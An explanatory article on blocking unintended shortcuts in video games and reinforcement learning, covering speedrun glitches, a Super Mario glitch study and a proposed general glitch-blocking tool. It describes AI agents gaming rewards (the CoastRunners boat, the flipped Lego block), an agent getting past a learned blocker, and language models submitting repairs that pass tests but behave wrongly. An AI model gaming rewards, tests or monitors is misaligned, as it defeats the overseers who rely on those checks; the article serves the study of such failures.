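# Anti-speedrun techniques: blocking unintended shortcuts in games and reinforcement learning

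## Speedruns, glitches and unintended shortcuts

Anti-speedrun techniques are methods for stopping a player, whether a person or a program, from finishing a game or task quickly by a route its designers did not intend. The label is informal and echoes a proposal for a "speedrun ruiner", a single tool that would block glitches in any game. Researchers and game studios developed most of these methods under other names, such as reward design, playtesting and human oversight of training. The problem arises both in speedrunning, where people try to finish video games as fast as possible, and in reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward.

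Scully-Blaker's *A Practiced Practice* defines speedrunning as completing a game as quickly as possible without cheats or cheat devices. This definition allows players to exploit faults in the game itself, and speedrunners often rely on them. A glitch is a software fault that makes a game behave in ways its designers did not intend. For example, a character might slip through a solid wall, or a player of Super Mario World might jump straight to the closing credits. *Super Mario in the Pernicious Kingdoms* (Forward, Hallett and colleagues, 2024) lists a record of 41 seconds for that game.

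A sequence break is the skipping or reordering of steps that the designers meant to be compulsory. The term dates from 2003, when a player of Metroid Prime collected two items, the Gravity Suit and the Ice Beam, without first fighting the boss the designers had put in the way. Not all sequence breaks need a glitch. Ricksand, in *Twere Well It Were Done Quickly*, describes one in The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time, a 1998 adventure game. The player jumps off a ledge holding a live bomb, and the blast throws the hero further than he could jump, into an area the designers had reserved for later. Because the bomb worked as programmed, Ricksand distinguishes a glitch (an unintended mechanic with an unintended result) from an exploit (an intended mechanic with an unintended result). The wider term "speedrun exploit" covers both, since it means any fast completion that uses a glitch or a route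 the designers did not intend.

### Who decides what counts

Speedrunners compete in categories, each with its own rules and leaderboard. *Automating Speedrun Routing* (Groß, Zühlke and Naujoks, 2021) describes the common ones. In an any% run, the player has to get from a defined start to a defined end by almost any means, no matter how much of the game they skip. In a 100% run, the player has to accomplish every objective, under a definition that the game's community agrees on. In a glitchless run, glitches are forbidden, and the community decides, often by poll, what counts as one. Tool-assisted runs are separate from these categories. Their makers script every input in advance, frame by frame (a frame is one update of the game's state, typically a sixtieth of a second on a console), and play the script back to show what a perfect run would look like.

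Speedrun categories can differ in which tricks they allow. In Ocarina of Time, a glitch called Reverse Bottle Adventure lets players add or remove inventory items based on the quantities of other items they hold or the internal numbers the game uses to track them. ZeldaSpeedRuns permits the glitch in the All Dungeons category, according to *all dungeons and glitchless added to ocarina of time leaderboards*, but bans it under the heading "GSR rules". ZeldaSpeedRuns' *Leaderboard Rules* allows glitches in almost all cases, and each category lists its own exceptions. Players may not physically tamper with the console unless a category allows it.

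Even "glitchless" has no fixed meaning. In 2023 SwordlessLink submitted two tool-assisted runs of Ocarina of Time as glitchless. *Submission #8036* (SwordlessLink, 2023) finished in 2 hours 3 minutes under a definition that the game's speedrunners had voted on, while *Submission #8267* (SwordlessLink, 2023) took 3 hours 26 minutes under a stricter one. Much of the gap is probably because the stricter category requires more quests, but the permitted tricks differ too. The looser rules allow the Recoil Jump, in which the hero blocks a blow in mid-air to cut short a backflip, and the stricter rules forbid it. Oddly, the stricter rules also ban clipping, which means passing through solid objects, but let a player walk through the back of a wall that is solid only from the front. They include the caveat that "these rules are not perfect, but they are the current standard."

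One principle that could replace the votes is to treat the game's code as its rules. Ricksand points out that this forbids nothing, since the code allows whatever a player manages to do, including using cheat codes. Leaving the matter to convention is also flawed, because the same run can set a record or be disqualified depending on the year. Ricksand proposes allowing a technique in a glitchless run only if it does not contradict what is true in the game's fictional world. Groß and colleagues reply that some technical faults do not affect the fictional world at all, and that what is true in that world depends partly on the audience. Their objection seems right, and it matters beyond leaderboards. Because the code does not record what its designers intended, anyone who wants a program to block exploits has to supply either a list of forbidden tricks or a person's judgment.

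### Why trained agents hurry

In RL, the agent is the program that acts, and the environment is the game, simulator or task software it acts in. At each step the agent chooses an action, and the environment responds with a new situation and a reward, which is often zero. An episode is one attempt, from a starting point to an ending such as victory, death or a time limit. The return is the total reward over the episode, and training adjusts the agent's choices to increase it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot that earns positive reward for moving a mug towards the sink and negative reward for breaking it.

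Many training set-ups also shrink rewards that arrive late. They use a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, so that a reward of *r* at step *k* adds γ^*k* × *r* to the return. Suppose that a game gives a reward of 1 only for reaching the end, and that the discount factor is 0.99. The intended route takes 500 steps and gives a return of 0.99^500, or about 0.0066. A glitch that cuts the route to 100 steps gives 0.99^100, or about 0.366. The return is about 56 times as large with the glitch, although both runs reach the same ending, because it depends on when the agent finishes and not on how it got there.

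An agent first has to find the shortcut by chance, and it may never find a glitch that needs forty exact inputs in a row during training. But once it has found a faster finish and can repeat it, the reward calculation heavily favours that finish.

Designers can also add a fixed penalty for every step to discourage delay. In Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* teaching slides, one task is to reach the top of a hill as quickly as possible, and the agent maximises its return by minimising the number of steps. The table shows calculations for the same two finishes under several settings.

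| Setting | Return, finish at step 100 | Return, finish at step 500 |
|---|---|---|
| No discount, no penalty | 1 | 1 |
| Discount 0.99, no penalty | 0.366 | 0.0066 |
| Discount 0.999, no penalty | 0.905 | 0.606 |
| No discount, penalty of 0.001 per step | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Discount 0.99 and penalty of 0.001 per step | 0.303 | −0.093 |

Raising the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 cuts the shortcut's advantage from 56 times to about 1.5 times, but never reverses it. At most, a designer can make the agent indifferent this way, as in the first row, where it has no reason to hurry or to avoid the glitch.

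Large step penalties can also make training favour a quick death over finishing. With no discount, a reward of 1 for finishing and a penalty of 0.01 per step, an agent that finishes at step 500 gets a return of 1 − 5 = −4, while one that gets itself killed at step 10 loses only 0.1.

### Exploits that rush and exploits that stall

A glitched finish is one form of reward hacking, which means earning high reward without doing the task as intended. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) reports a collection of around 60 examples. In one, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down instead of stacking it.

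Dharna and colleagues sort the causes into two overlapping groups. In the first, the reward is wrong, as with the Lego block, and the fix is to change what the agent earns reward for. In the second, the reward is reasonable but the environment has a flaw, and the fix is to repair the bug or enforce a rule everyone had assumed. Walking through a wall to the finish line belongs mostly in the second group.

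Whether a trick is a problem depends on the purpose, much as it does on a leaderboard. Krakovna and colleagues observe that a researcher who uses Atari games only to compare learning algorithms may not care whether an agent wins through a loophole. For someone who wants the blocks stacked, the loophole is a failure. They place the flipped block on a spectrum with Move 37, the surprising and excellent move that the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016, and admit that they have no objective way to distinguish the two kinds of surprise. Speedrunners have no objective test either, and use polls and lists to decide which tricks to allow.

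Many cases of reward hacking have nothing to do with speed. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known one, in a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. Players are supposed to finish the race, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course. The researchers used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect progress in the race. Their agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and drove the wrong way, it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players without having to finish the course.

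Discounting didn't hurry the boat to the finish because a stream of small rewards can outweigh one large reward at the end. Suppose the earlier game, with its final reward of 1 and discount factor of 0.99, also had a target worth 0.1 that reappeared every 10 steps. An agent that circled the target indefinitely would collect a return of about 0.95, against 0.366 for using the glitch to finish at step 100. Raising the discount factor to 0.999 would reduce the pressure to rush, but circling would then return about 9.9, against 0.905 for finishing. A change that weakens the incentive to take a shortcut can therefore strengthen the incentive never to finish. A step penalty above 0.01 would cancel out the reward from circling, but it would also increase the pressure to rush.

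Krakovna and colleagues treat the CoastRunners points as a shaping reward, which is a reward for intermediate progress that makes a long task easier to learn. Shaping rewards can change which behaviour is best unless they are "potential-based", meaning that every situation has a fixed score and the agent is rewarded only for the change in score, with the discount factor applied to the new score. An agent that goes round in a circle then gains nothing overall, because it loses on the way back what it gained on the way out. Points from targets that reappear are not potential-based, because the agent can collect them again each time it circles.

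Other agents have stalled in similar ways. Dharna and colleagues report StarCraft II agents that earned reward for damaging enemy shields, so they let the shields recharge to damage them again. They also describe a Pokémon Red agent, rewarded for seeing new screens, that stayed in the starting town near some animated water and flowers. Its developer fixed this by raising the threshold for what counted as new, which changed the reward but not the speed of play.

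NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, is a less clear-cut case. The player must fetch an amulet from the depths and carry it out, a feat called ascension. The organisers of a 2021 contest ranked entries by number of ascensions and then by median in-game score. No entry came close to ascending, so the median score decided the ranking. Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues (2022) report in *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* that some teams deliberately kept their agents on the top levels of the dungeon.

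Staying near the surface gives up some points, because *The NetHack Learning Environment (2020)* describes the early score as coming mainly from killing monsters and descending levels. But it kept weak characters away from dangerous monsters, which mattered because the contest rotated the starting characters and a median depends on how the weaker half fares. Hambro and colleagues think it also contributed to the large number of characters that fainted from hunger and died. The winning entry reached a median of 5,300 points, while human runs that end in ascension average 6.98 million.

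At least some high-scoring agents were programmed to camp on the early levels, though Dharna and colleagues write that many "learned" to do so. Hand-coded bots took the top three places overall, and the winner, AutoAscend, stayed on the first level until it reached experience level 8 and then descended fast, according to *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024). The best entry in the neural-network track also showed signs of keeping to the first level, and it too explored by hand-written rules. The scoring system pushed human programmers towards camping, whether or not their agents used a learning algorithm. Hambro and colleagues suggest that future contests might give credit for milestones instead.

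Anti-speedrun measures target exploits that let a player or agent reach the end too quickly. They may not help with the boat in the lagoon or the camper on level one, because neither agent is taking a shortcut or hurrying to finish.

### Two ways to slow an agent

"Slowing down" a speedrunner can mean closing the shortcut so that the runner has to complete the task as intended. A developer can repair the wall, a rule can end the episode without reward when the agent leaves the track, or a blocker (a person or program that intercepts an action and substitutes another before it takes effect) can turn the character back. In the worked example, closing the glitch leaves the 500-step route as the fastest. The agent then gets a much weaker learning signal, because finishing is worth 0.0066 instead of 0.366.

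It can also mean throttling, which means slowing the game clock or limiting how often or how quickly the agent may act. Throttling may not reduce the shortcut's advantage. If the clock runs at half speed but each route still takes the same number of steps, the glitch is still worth 56 times as much as the honest finish. If throttling doubles the number of steps on both routes, to 200 and 1,000, the ratio rises to about 3,100, which gives the agent more reason to cheat.

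Limiting how quickly the agent can act can still defeat a trick that depends on fast or exactly timed inputs. But slowing the game itself while letting the agent act on every frame makes such tricks easier. Makers of tool-assisted speedruns have long slowed games down, or advanced them one frame at a time, to make difficult glitches easier to perform.

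## What speedrunners exploit: 237 glitches in four Super Mario games

Designers have to notice a shortcut before they can block it, and some glitches leave much clearer traces than others. Forward and colleagues sorted 237 known glitches from four Super Mario games by the programming mistake that seemed to cause each one. Super Mario Bros. (1985), Super Mario Bros. 3 (1988) and Super Mario World (1990) are two-dimensional side-scrollers. Super Mario 64 (1996) is three-dimensional and accounts for 115 of the glitches, nearly half.

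### How the study sorted the glitches

The glitch descriptions came from the Super Mario Wiki, a fan-written encyclopedia. The researchers reproduced all but three of the glitches in the 2D games. They lacked the skill to reproduce those in Super Mario 64, so they relied on other players' videos.

The researchers labelled the causes of the glitches using the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of programming flaws, and added their own labels where nothing in it fitted. They grouped the labels under broader headings from "Seven Pernicious Kingdoms", a scheme with eight headings. One researcher labelled the 2D games and another labelled Super Mario 64. A third merged the two sets, and the team discussed them until everyone agreed. They ended up with 32 labels, 25 from the catalogue and seven new.

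The "time and state" category contained 107 glitches, or 45 per cent. It covers faults in the order in which a program does things and in the information it carries over from earlier. The most common label in this category was incomplete cleanup, where a program fails to clear an old value. In Super Mario Bros. 3, for instance, a player who uses a warp whistle while on a boat can walk on the sea after arriving, apparently because the game never switches off Mario's ability to cross water.

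Mishandled unusual situations accounted for another 46 glitches. Errors in input validation and representation, such as overflowing counters and reads from the wrong part of memory, accounted for 42, or 18 per cent (the study's table doesn't support the figure of "a third" in its text). General code quality accounted for 21, badly drawn level boundaries for 20, and misuse of a programming interface for one.

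Input validation glitches fell from 50 per cent of the total in Super Mario Bros. (1985) to 5 per cent in Super Mario 64 (1996), while time and state glitches rose from 28 to 54 per cent. Forward and colleagues suggest that experience and better programming tools removed the simple mistakes. Meanwhile, the code grew from about 8,000 lines to more than 600,000, so its parts could interfere with each other in more ways.

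That is plausible, but the labelling may have exaggerated some of the differences. The researcher who labelled Super Mario 64 attributed 17 glitches to the program checking something and then acting on the result too late. The researcher who labelled the three flat games never used that label. Two other labels, for events that get out of sync, were applied to 14 glitches in the flat games and none in Super Mario 64. The two researchers may have given similar faults different names. This would not change the 45 per cent figure, because all three labels fall under "time and state", but that figure relies heavily on Super Mario 64 and drops to 37 per cent in the flat games alone.

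The seven new labels cover 58 glitches, about a quarter of the total.

| New label | Glitches | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad boundary definition | 20 | The edges of a level or object leave a gap | Mario jumps from a boundary wall onto a castle roof that should be out of reach |
| Correct but surprising behaviour | 14 | The program works as intended, with an odd result | Mario enters a pipe too early on a scrolling screen and dies after he is inside |
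| Entity limit | 9 | The game has no room for another object | An enemy plant is present but invisible |
| State exit too early | 5 | A change of state ends before the next state is ready | Mario steps off a shell at once and the level's music restarts |
| Incorrectly shared behaviour | 5 | Two different objects act alike | A flying bullet behaves like a lift |
| Improper correction of illegal state | 3 | Repairing one fault causes another | The game pushes Mario out of one wall and through the one behind him |
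| Failure to recheck a condition | 2 | The game omits a second check | A vine stops growing when it scrolls off the screen |

Not every glitch on the list saves time, as several of these examples show. Another glitch ends the game if Mario loses a life while he has 128 lives. The study counts each glitch once, whether speedrunners use it in every run or never, so its percentages describe the known faults in these games, not how much time players save with them.

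The labels are also educated guesses, because Forward and colleagues chose to infer each cause from what happens on screen, even though fans had reconstructed source code for some of the games. The Cutting Room Floor's *Bugs:Super Mario 64 (Nintendo 64)* uses the code to explain its best-known case, the backwards long jump, which makes Mario shoot backwards at very high speed. Each long jump multiplies his horizontal speed by 1.5. The code caps the result at 48 going forwards but has no cap going backwards, because drag normally keeps that speed to about 16. Someone watching the screen could only guess that a cap was missing. If a staircase or slope cuts each jump short before drag can act, the multiplications compound, and ten in a row would raise his speed about 58-fold. According to Super Mario Wiki's *List of Super Mario 64 glitches*, this is enough to carry him up an "endless" staircase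 that should hold him back until he has 70 stars, the items that measure progress.

Lists like the wiki's are never complete. HotHardware's *Super Mario 64's Secret Door Is Finally Opened After 28 Years* describes a player who got through a supposedly unusable door by combining two known tricks.

### The wall jump

In Super Mario Bros., Mario should need ground under him to jump, but a player can make him jump again off the side of a wall. Forward and colleagues trace this to the order of two routines. On every frame, the game moves Mario according to his speed without checking for obstacles, then pushes him back out if he ends up inside a wall. When the player presses the jump button, a separate routine starts a jump if there is a solid block immediately below Mario.

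The jump routine finishes before the game has pushed Mario out of the wall. For a moment he is slightly inside it with one of its bricks under his feet, and the brick counts as ground in the test. According to TASVideos, a site that hosts tool-assisted speedruns, Mario needs some speed towards the wall, his feet have to meet it at a boundary between blocks (there is one every 16 pixels), and he has to sink at least one pixel into it.

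During a wall jump, a program monitoring Mario's position would find him inside solid brick. It can find the same thing when he runs into a wall, because the game moves him first and corrects his position afterwards. A rule against overlapping a wall would therefore produce false positives throughout an ordinary game. The overlap is suspicious when Mario starts a jump during it and was in the air just before. To detect the wall jump, the program needs a record of the last few frames as well as his current position.

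### The rabbit and the locked door

Some doors in Super Mario 64 open only when the player has collected enough stars, and one in the castle basement requires 30. A yellow rabbit named MIPS appears in the basement once the player has 15. According to Ukikipedia's *MIPS*, speedrunners aiming to finish with only 16 stars use him to get past the door.

The player picks up the rabbit and backs Mario against the door. The game checks that Mario is within bounds while he is holding the rabbit. When the player puts the rabbit down, the game shifts Mario a few pixels backwards, because the model of him holding a rabbit is bigger than the normal one. It doesn't check his position again, so the shift takes him through the door. Software engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use fault, in which a program tests a condition and acts on the result after the condition has changed.

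This glitch leaves less to detect than the wall jump. Mario moves only a few pixels and ends up in a part of the castle that any player with 30 stars may enter. The evidence is that he is past the door with too few stars and the door never opened. A monitoring program could catch this by comparing his location with his star count, but only if someone had specified which areas lie behind which doors and how many stars each door needs.

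### The race in zero seconds

Koopa the Quick is a turtle who challenges Mario to race to a flag on a mountaintop. The game offers the race when Mario comes near Koopa. If Mario is mid-jump, the game waits for him to land and doesn't check again whether he is still nearby.

The Mushroom Kingdom's *Super Mario 64 (N64)* gives the steps. The player puts on a cap that lets Mario fly and takes off close to the turtle, which triggers the challenge but delays its appearance. Still in the air, Mario flies into a cannon, which fires him to a second cannon on a floating island, and that one fires him to the mountaintop. The challenge appears when he lands beside the flag. When the player accepts, the timer starts and immediately stops at zero, because Mario is already at the finish.

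A finishing time of zero is the easiest of these traces to detect, and a rule against it would never penalise an honest runner. But the rule would miss other shortcuts. Ukikipedia's *In-Game Timer records* lists a tool-assisted run of the same race that takes 1.73 seconds without this glitch, by building up speed with backwards long jumps before the race begins. A human player has recorded about 5.4 seconds by launching from a cannon in the flying cap, talking to the turtle and flying on to the top. To catch these runs too, somebody would have to decide how fast an honest run can be. The same delayed challenge can also leave the timer running to its maximum of 9 minutes 59.99 seconds, so the glitch doesn't always produce a short time.

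The timer is also misleading because, as Ukikipedia notes, the preparations for these records happen before it starts and make the whole task take longer. An RL designer who rewarded a low race time would be rewarding long preparation, while one who counted every step from the start of the episode would not. Mario's distance from the turtle when the race begins would be a more reliable check than either time. It would detect the zero-second race before the timer started, though it might miss the run that talks to the turtle normally and arrives with speed already built up.

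### The jump to the credits

The Super Mario World trick is a different kind of exploit because the player writes instructions for the console. Hackaday's *Reprogramming Super Mario World from Inside* (2015) describes how a player, SethBling, did this by hand on the original hardware, using a method Jeffw356 had found on an emulator (software that imitates a console).

The game keeps a table of the horizontal positions of the objects in a level. The player fills this table with chosen numbers by moving turtle shells and other objects to exact spots. He then gets Yoshi, the dinosaur Mario rides, to eat a Charging Chuck, an enemy normally immune to Yoshi's tongue. The game has no proper instructions for this event and runs the table as program code. freek.dev's *Reprogramming Super Mario World* (2015) reports that the number recording the game's current mode then changes from 0x14 (normal play)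 to 0x1C (midway through the credits).

A faster version replaces the shells with button presses. Doomsday31415 (2019), in *Submission #6432*, sets out how a tool-assisted run reaches the credits in 41.68 seconds:

1. Mario grabs a coin just after Yoshi starts to eat it, which leaves an empty object on Yoshi's tongue.
2. A Charging Chuck appears at that moment and becomes the thing Yoshi eats.
3. The game tries to apply the effect of eating it and jumps to an address that has no memory behind it.
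4. The processor treats whatever value it last handled as its next instruction. Through a long and very lucky chain of these, it arrives at the place where the console stores the state of the controller.
5. For three frames, the button presses themselves run as code. They set the game mode and the cutscene number and restart the main program, and the credits play.

Hackaday also describes a simpler trick of the same type in Super Mario Bros. 3, where a pipe glitch triggers the planted code.

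A monitoring program would detect little wrong until the Chuck is on Yoshi's tongue. Mario moves about, shells lie on the ground and Yoshi eats things. Each value could occur in fair play, and only the combination is dangerous. Then the credits start although the player hasn't finished a single level. A program that compares the ending with the number of levels completed would detect the contradiction, but the exploit has already succeeded by the time the mode changes. In the tool-assisted version, the button presses run as code for only about a twentieth of a second. The program could still withhold a reward or reject a record.

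The monitor could also be fooled. Forward and colleagues mention a demonstration in which players used similar bugs to turn Super Mario World into a version of Super Mario Maker while it was running. Anyone with that much control could presumably mark every level as complete before starting the credits. To prevent this, the monitor would need its own record of the player's progress, stored where the game's code can't change it. Forbidding Yoshi to eat a Charging Chuck would stop both versions of the trick earlier, but nobody would think to write that rule without already knowing the trick.

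### Sorting by technique instead of by fault

In *Wrong Warping, Sequence Breaking, and Running through Code*, Newman (2019) examines speedruns of Ocarina of Time from the player's side. Groß and colleagues summarise his three categories. "Hidden affordances" are better ways of using what the designers put in, such as walking backwards because the hero moves faster that way. "Exploiting inconsistencies" means using bugs, such as slipping through a wall. In "manipulation and reconstruction", players use knowledge of the game's inner workings to make connections that the designers never built. The inventory glitch Reverse Bottle Adventure is one example.

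Newman classifies glitches by what the player does, while Forward and colleagues classify them by the programmer's mistake. The wall jump and the rabbit clip would both count as exploiting inconsistencies in Newman's scheme, but the Mario study labels them differently because one comes from routines running in the wrong order and the other from a missing second check. Forward and colleagues liken the credits jump to a heap overflow, a type of memory error, which would put it in the same broad category as the life counter that fails at 128. These two are far apart in Newman's scheme because the life counter failure is a plain bug, while the credits jump takes detailed knowledge of the console.

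They also disagree about what counts as a glitch. Groß and colleagues use the word only for Newman's second and third categories, which exclude walking backwards. Forward and colleagues include 14 cases in which the program probably worked correctly, among them a way to collect unlimited coins. A blocker built on their list would interfere with some play that Newman's scheme might class as skilful use of the rules.

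Earlier researchers classified glitches in other ways. According to Forward and colleagues, Bainbridge and Bainbridge examined 751 glitches in 155 games in 2007 and assigned causes to 580 of them, using ten broad codes. Lewis and colleagues sorted bugs in 2010 by how they appear, including whether they unfold over time. Two types appear in all three studies: objects in places they shouldn't be, and odd responses to situations the programmers hadn't planned for. This is modest evidence that the Mario results apply to other games.

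None of these schemes determines which glitches developers should block. *Players' Perception of Bugs and Glitches in Video Games* (Backus, 2025) describes a case from earlier research in which a developer treated two helpful bugs differently. The developer patched the one that let players avoid paying for something, but declared the other, which saved them a little time and effort, a feature. For the six players Backus interviewed, a bug's type mattered less than its frequency, context and result.

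### What a detector would need

The four example glitches each need a different check: recent movement for the wall jump, intended order for the locked door, starting conditions for the race, and an independent record of progress for the credits. A detector that checked only for impossible values would catch the zero-second finish and the runaway backwards speed, but it would miss the rabbit clip and detect the credits jump too late to prevent it.

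A monitor could even miss a value that really is impossible. Super Mario 64 stores Mario's position as a number with a very wide range, but converts it to a 16-bit integer, which has only 65,536 possible values, when it checks for collisions. If he is far enough outside the level, the converted number wraps round and the game treats him as if he were inside it. A monitor could detect this from the stored position but not from the converted number.

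Some shortcuts involve no strange values. According to TASVideos, Super Mario Bros. keeps a single record of where the pipes on the current screen lead, and updates it as the screen scrolls. In the game's last level, a player can walk slightly past a pipe, turn round and enter it, and come out in a later area instead of going back to the beginning. Walking and entering a pipe are both intended actions, so the only evidence of a glitch is that the pipe led to the wrong place.

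Limiting an agent to human speed wouldn't block any of the four glitches either, since people have performed all of them on real consoles. It would stop the fastest version of the credits jump, which needs exact new button presses on each of three consecutive frames, but SethBling's version would still work.

Automatically correcting a player's position can create new glitches. The wall jump happens while the game is pushing Mario out of a wall, and three glitches in the study come from the game's attempts to repair an illegal position. Players would also look for ways to abuse a blocker that moved them back whenever it found them somewhere impossible. The blocker would sometimes penalize players who weren't trying to exploit anything. Forward and colleagues mention a Super Mario 64 player who completed a level thanks to what people believe was a cosmic ray flipping a single bit in the console's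 memory.

All these checks depend on facts about a particular game, such as which door needs 30 stars, where one pipe should lead and which number in memory means "credits". Super Mario 64 players have built up so much of this knowledge that some are developing a memory-watching program just for that game, according to TASVideos.

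## The speedrun ruiner: a proposal for one tool that blocks glitches in any game

*Speedrun ruiner research idea*, a short post that was on the forum LessWrong by May 2024, proposes a single program that could block glitches in any game. It would read the running game's memory and detect glitchy behaviour without being told which number holds the hero's position or which door needs 30 stars. The post likens it to "a cheat engine in reverse". A cheat engine helps a player find and change values in a running game's memory, such as health or money. The proposed tool would find the same values and stop players from changing them in ways the designers hadn't intended.

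The author wants to protect AI training. The central claim is that a tool able to stop players from glitching games in general would probably also work well in RL for advanced AI systems, short of superintelligent ones. The post's alternative title is "RL reward+environment autorobustifier", meaning something that automatically makes rewards and environments harder to exploit. The author argues by analogy that speedrunners and RL training are both very good at finding faults. In both settings, somebody has to distinguish brilliant play from exploiting a glitch, and nobody can define the difference formally. The check also has to be cheap, and fast enough not to delay the game or the research. Jay Bailey, another LessWrong user, makes a similar comparison and recommends the more convoluted speedrun glitches for building intuition about strong optimisation.

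The author also exaggerates in writing that every RL system ever trained exploited glitches until people patched them. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine deliberately faulty rewards, and the more capable agents did worse at the real task in only five cases. But the problem is common enough for the proposal to make sense.

The author gives an 80 per cent chance that the idea is worth pursuing, 25 per cent that somebody can build a general anti-speedrun tool, and 50 per cent that its methods would transfer well to modern RL training. If the last figure assumes that the tool exists, the chance that somebody builds it and its methods transfer well is 12.5 per cent. These are quick guesses. The author had thought of the idea 20 minutes earlier and hadn't checked whether anyone else had proposed or built it. In a later edit, the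 author describes it as one more easy addition to a monitoring system, not a panacea.

### A score for the tool

The post includes a rule by which a person could score the tool on a given game.

| What happens | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| The game becomes unplayable | Score becomes −1 |
| The tool blocks a glitch | Add 10 × the glitch's importance |
| The tool blocks clever but fair play | Subtract 5 × that play's benefit in the game |
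| The game lags | Multiply by the proportion of frames dropped |
| The tool needs glitch-free runs to learn from | Subtract 2 × (hours to make the runs ÷ hours to discover the glitch) |

The proposal doesn't give a scale for importance or benefit, so suppose both run from 0 to 1. A tool blocks a glitch of importance 0.8, which adds 8 points, and a fair trick with a benefit of 0.6, which subtracts 3, leaving 5. The game drops 10 per cent of its frames, so multiplying by the 90 per cent it keeps gives 4.5. People spent 2 hours recording clean runs, and the glitch took 20 hours to find. This subtracts 2 × 2/20, or 0.2, so the final score is 4.3.

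The rule in the post multiplies by frames dropped, which would reward lag. The same tool would score −0.2 with no frames dropped, 0.3 with a tenth dropped and 2.3 with half dropped. The author presumably meant frames kept, so the example multiplies by that instead.

The corrected rule still has two loopholes, both the kind of reward error that the tool is supposed to guard against. A tool whose only effect is to block one fair trick with a benefit of 1 scores −5, while a tool that crashes the game scores −1. A program trained on this score would therefore do better to crash the game whenever it expected a result below −1. Lag also raises a negative score, because multiplying it by a fraction brings it closer to zero. Dropping half the frames, for example, changes −5 to −2.5. A designer could fix both faults by ranking an unplayable game below every other outcome and subtracting points for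 lag.

The tool is meant to close shortcuts, and any slowdown it causes counts against it. A footnote explains why the rule measures lag rather than processor load. Extra loading time between levels is acceptable, but delays to frequent or important actions are very bad. In a turn-based game, the tool only needs to be faster than the player.

The last line of the rule allows for a tool that learns from examples of normal play, but such a tool saves little work if making the examples takes longer than finding the glitch by hand.

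### Why one tool for every game is hard

A game's memory contains positions, timers and item counts, but no record of what the designers intended. The code sometimes contains hints, such as the number 30 in the routine for the locked door in Super Mario 64. A general tool would have to work out that this number applies to everything beyond the door, not just to opening it, because the rabbit trick gets Mario through without opening the door.

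Clean runs could supply some of what is missing. From enough of them, a tool might learn that Mario always has at least 30 stars when he is in that part of the castle. Programmers call a condition that always holds during normal running an invariant. But the tool can only learn from the runs it has. If every recorded player reached the door with 35 stars, it could learn 35 as the threshold and block a fair player who arrived with 30. More runs would reduce such mistakes but take more human hours.

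The tool also has to find the important values by itself. A person with a cheat engine can move the character, see which numbers in memory change, and narrow down the candidates. A program could do the same by pressing buttons and checking memory. However, the camera's position changes along with the character's, so the program could confuse the two. Many modern games also store the same value at a different address each time they run. A game may keep several versions of one value, as Super Mario 64 does with Mario's position, and the tool could track the wrong one.

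Once the tool has found the player's position in memory, it has to decide which changes are suspicious. A sudden jump might mean that the player has clipped through a wall, but entering a pipe, dying and restarting, or triggering a cutscene can look the same in memory.

Players will also adapt. During training, the tool becomes part of the environment, and an agent keeps earning reward from any glitch the tool misses. Pan and colleagues warn that detectors used this way have to withstand an agent whose training pushes it to get past them. In an earlier experiment with the Atari game Road Runner, an agent did get past a learned blocker. Stronger attackers also find more holes, so a blocker that held against one generation of agents might fail against the next. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examines 49 tasks in which a language model has to repair faulty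 software and tests check the repair. In 22.4 per cent of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 found a repair that passed the tests but behaved differently from the correct one. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 57.8 per cent.

In reply to a commenter, the author concedes that someone could easily write a game that breaks the tool, but says the important question is whether an agent could easily break it in an ordinary game.

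### Seven false alarms for one glitch

Even a very accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms, because glitches are rare. Suppose a detector flags every sudden jump in a player's position. A 20-minute session at 60 frames a second contains 72,000 frames. If doors, pipes and restarts cause one legal jump every 10,000 frames, and the player performs one real glitch, the detector raises about seven false alarms and one true one, even though it is wrong about only one frame in 10,000.

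Adding a second check that recognised 90 per cent of the legal jumps would cut false alarms to about 0.7 per glitch. To build it, somebody would need to know which jumps are legal. A list of doors would be enough, but a person would have to write one for each game. A tool could instead compile the list from clean runs, though it would then include only the doors those players used.

The ratio is worse early in training, when an agent hasn't yet found any glitch. If it plays a thousand 20-minute episodes before finding one, the simple detector raises about 7,200 alarms, all false. Blocking each one would close every door in the game. The agent would then learn a different game from the one its designers intended, and might never reach the part with the glitch. Under the post's scoring rule, the person would presumably call that game unplayable and give it −1.

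Such a ratio is tolerable in a detector that only reports possible faults, because a person can dismiss seven false reports to find one real fault, but a blocker acts on all eight, including the seven where nothing is wrong.

### Objections from readers

One reader called the idea "pretty much impossible". The author repeated the 25 per cent estimate and suggested finding the stored values for position, score and inventory and watching them for sudden changes. The reader thought this would be much more feasible for a program built for one game. The author replied that the tool should handle all games and find the values automatically, though it would certainly fail sometimes.

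Judging by known glitches, watching for sudden changes wouldn't achieve much. The rabbit trick moves Mario only a few pixels. Pan and colleagues describe an even subtler case in Riverraid, an Atari game in which the player flies a plane up a river. They rewarded agents for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Some agents found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the game carried on around it, so the plane's position was suspicious because it didn't change.

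Changes in inventory are also hard to judge, because items in Ocarina of Time can appear suddenly through the Reverse Bottle Adventure glitch or when the player opens a treasure chest. A tool that catches a few kinds of glitch in many games may be possible, but a 25 per cent chance of building one that works well in general seems too high.

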